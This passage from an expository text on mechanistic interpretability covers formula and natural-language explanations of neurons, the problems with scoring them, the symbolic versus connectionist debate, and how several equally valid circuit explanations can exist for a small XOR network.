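A formula may also be long only because the vocabulary lacks a word for what the unit detects. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which the labels don't include. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69 per cent detected some meaningful combination. The other 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things, as one would expect if features share units.

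A better search for formulas would hardly raise the scores. The usual search keeps only a handful of promising formulas at each length, so it can miss the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a method that always finds the best short formula. In a network of the same type, the usual search had missed that formula for 9 per cent of units. Using it for those units raised their average overlap only from 0.073 to 0.077.

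A unit can fit a short formula well without helping the network answer correctly. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The better a formula described a unit, the less accurate the network was when that unit was active (correlation −0.60). For example, one unit responded when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it made the network more likely to answer "contradiction". Such units are easy to describe because they rely on shortcuts. In the image network, accuracy was higher when the active unit fit its formula better, though the correlation was weaker (0.31).

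### Descriptions in words

To explain a unit in a language model, researchers usually have another language model describe it in ordinary words. A model then uses the description to predict how active the unit will be on each token of some text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

In 2023 OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of the 307,200 MLP units in GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025).

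Even these high scores overstated how well the descriptions fit. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested 300 of the top-scoring descriptions by checking whether each unit was active on the texts that its description picks out, and on no others. The average F1 score, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.56. OpenAI had scored each description on only ten texts, five on which the unit was very active and five chosen at random. Suppose a description wrongly includes the number 2001, and 1 per cent of texts contain that number. Five random texts will reveal the mistake only about 5 per cent of the time.

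The order of the texts also revealed part of the answer, because OpenAI's files list the five texts with the highest activations first. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested a rule that ignores the description and predicts activity on the first five texts. The rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

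Chen then ran a fairer test on text cut at random points. It covered 49 features of GPT-2 small, found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. The best predictor's correlation with the actual activations was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among the features. The descriptions clearly contain information about the features, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in the activations.

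These numbers depend heavily on the details of the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored features of the small model Pythia-160M on four collections of text and got average correlations from 0.57 to 0.71. The scores of individual features were much less stable. With a new random sample of texts from the same collection, the ten best-described features overlapped with the previous ten only about as much as chance would predict. So it is hard to tell which features can be described well in words, even when the average looks respectable.

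### What a rule leaves out

The unit that needs five of its ten inputs shows how a rule can lose accuracy. Suppose the unit also has 100 weak inputs, each with a weight of 0.02. It outputs the amount by which the weighted total exceeds 4.5, or zero if it doesn't.

| What is on | Total | Unit's output | "At least 5 of the 10 strong inputs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 strong inputs at 1 | 5 | 0.5 | true |
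| 10 strong inputs at 1 | 10 | 5.5 | true |
| 5 strong inputs at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0 | true, if 0.9 counts as on |
| 4 strong inputs at 1 and 50 weak ones | 5 | 0.5 | false |

The rule treats the first two rows alike, although the unit's output is 11 times as large in the second. This difference doesn't matter if the next unit is saturated in both cases. But if the output is added directly to a token's logit with a weight of 1, the difference of 5 multiplies that token's odds by about 150.

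Dividing a unit's activations into ranges and finding a formula for each can recover some information about how strongly the unit activates. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) turns these formulas back into numbers by predicting the midpoint of the range whose formula is true. For example, if a range runs from 4 to 6, activations of 4.1 and 5.9 would both become 5. Narrower ranges lose less information but need more formulas.

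The weak inputs cause a subtler problem. If about half of them are on at any time, they add about 1 to the total, and we can correct the rule by changing it to "at least 4 of the 10". Towell and Shavlik's method makes this kind of correction when it retrains the biases. But if the weak inputs rise and fall together, no fixed number of strong inputs is always right. When some kind of text turns all 100 weak inputs on, they add 2, and three strong inputs are enough. When another kind turns them all off, even four are too few.

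Any rule with only "on" and "off" will also be wrong in some cases near the cut-off. For example, the unit is inactive when its five inputs are 0.9 but slightly active when they are 0.92. The rule becomes less accurate the more often such cases occur. A rule about a number's last digit loses almost no accuracy this way, but one about the number of characters in a line would lose more.

### Approximations, symbols and compiled programs

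People have disagreed for decades about what to conclude when rules fit a network only roughly. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) that symbolic rules approximate a continuous process, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. On this view, an exact account has to describe the units themselves, and a unit's activation rarely stands for anything we have a word for.

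Smolensky's example was a network that answered questions about an electrical circuit. It gave answers that followed from the laws of electricity when the question was consistent and it had enough time, although it did not store those laws as rules to apply in sequence. Its answers got worse gradually if the question was inconsistent or time was short. Similarly, a simple rule predicts nearly all the answers of the small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, but it only approximates how they compute those answers.

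In the same year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that thought needs symbolic structure. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explained this by proposing that the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, and that mental operations respond to how the parts are arranged. Training could give a network both abilities or, just as easily, only one, so being a network doesn't explain why people have both. They also argued that if a network does contain symbolic structure, it is just one way to build a symbolic system, as transistors are one way to build a computer.

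Language models provide some evidence for each side. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever token followed it, much like an operation on a variable. But Llama-3-8B was much better at multiplication problems written in Python code than at the same calculations written in words. A system that applied one symbolic rule to both would show such a gap only if it often failed to convert the words into the right calculation.

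*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs them, and its activations to the computer's memory. To understand a compiled program without its source code, we have to work out which parts of memory hold which variables, because an instruction such as "y = x + 5" means little until we know what x and y are. Similarly, a weight makes sense only once we know which features it connects.

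Comparing networks to programs also explains why understanding a network might be possible. A program's code is a finite description of what it does on every possible input, even when there are too many inputs for anyone to check. Olah doesn't expect such a description of a network to be short, and thinks that reading a network will be at least as hard as reading a large, complicated program. Ordinary programs are full of additions and multiplications, and their variables often hold numbers instead of true or false, so the comparison doesn't favour logic over arithmetic.

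Boleda regards language models as a mixture of the symbolic and the continuous, partly because language itself mixes the two. In English, "a student is" is grammatical and "a student are" is not. Yet many speakers accept both "a group of students is" and "a group of students are", and no firm rule separates "fast" from "swift". Attention heads vary in a similar way. In BERT, a language model from 2018, one head links "its" sharply to the noun it belongs to, even with five tokens in between, while another spreads its attention broadly with no clear pattern.

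Boleda notes that the evidence for nearly discrete processing comes overwhelmingly from areas such as grammar, where symbolic theories have worked best. Networks may be more discrete in these areas, but researchers may also find it easier to recognise rules that linguists have already written down. Boleda also cites a study that found that about 90 per cent of the attention heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles.

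Another option is to treat a trained network as a Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates. The argument is that networks still work well when engineers store their numbers with fewer bits, so small differences in those numbers can't matter much. On this view, training needs smooth arithmetic to make small adjustments, but the finished network is discrete. Logic gate networks fit this view well.

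For ordinary networks the argument is weaker. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values rather than two. And every calculation on a chip is already a Boolean circuit, so we learn little about a network's procedure by calling it one. Complexity theorists have found it very hard to prove much about circuits in general, so if we treat networks as circuits, we are unlikely to find a method that could explain every one. It may be more realistic to look for particular procedures in particular networks.

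### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect fit doesn't guarantee that a rule is the only right one. La Rosa and Gilpin give the example of a unit that fits two formulas equally well:

- (ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room
- (flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit

The formulas disagree only about ball pits in dining rooms, and the images contain none. A new photograph of one could settle the matter.

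Sometimes no new input would help. The blog post *Paper Spotlight* describes a network that computes XOR with three sigmoid units whose weights are so large that they act as switches. The units h₁ and h₂ copy the two inputs, and h₃ is 1 when both are 1. The output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is more than 0.5. Two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, each explain the network with a pair of intermediate values:

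| Inputs | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Alice: h₁ − h₃, h₂ − h₃ | Bob: h₁ + h₂ − h₃, 1 − h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

Alice's values mean "only the first input is on" and "only the second input is on", and the output is their OR. Bob's values mean "at least one input is on" and "the inputs are not both on", and the output is their AND. The two accounts use different final gates, but both are correct for every input.

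We can't choose between Alice's and Bob's rules by overwriting the activations. Forcing both of Alice's values to 1 gives an output of 1, as OR requires, and forcing both of Bob's to 0 gives 0, as AND requires, even though no input produces either combination. The output depends only on h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, which Alice and Bob split differently.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two layers of three units, small enough to search exhaustively. In one experiment, they first looked for circuits and found 85, each a part of the network that computed XOR perfectly without the rest. On average, they could label the units in each circuit as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

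In another experiment, the researchers started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tested two of 56 logical formulas for XOR and found 159 places where the network perfectly matched one of them, including some for each formula. In a perfect match, changing an intermediate value has the same effect in the formula and in the network.

As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. In its last few layers alone, they found 3,209 circuits that worked.

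These counts probably exaggerate the problem for bigger tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to rule out an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model performs far more than four tasks with the same weights, which may leave fewer possible explanations. But Méloux and colleagues point out that someone would have to show this, and nobody can list all the circuits in a large model.

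One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. By that standard, Alice and Bob are both right. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. This is partly true of the various accounts of modular addition too.

Researchers who want a single explanation need stricter tests. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and an explanation that uses one more unit than its rival isn't obviously wrong. Méloux and colleagues find it more promising to require that an explanation cover all of the network's states, and that researchers show that every part it leaves out has no effect. They also suggest combining several independent kinds of test, as neuroscientists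 do.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. They argue that a network's own computation is a kind of explanation, so there is a real explanation to extract. They only conjecture that people can understand it, and call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

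Their standard rules out explanations that match only the outputs, such as the AND formula containing a division that a search program found for one of the Discrete Transformer's modules. Alice and Bob both pass if an explanation may add and subtract activations before comparing them with its own steps, but both fail if each step has to match a single unit. In the explanation that passes, two units copy the inputs, a third computes their AND, and the output unit adds the inputs, subtracts twice the AND and applies a cut-off. This is a weighted rule with one logic gate inside it, much like the rules that Towell and Shavlik's method could not simplify.
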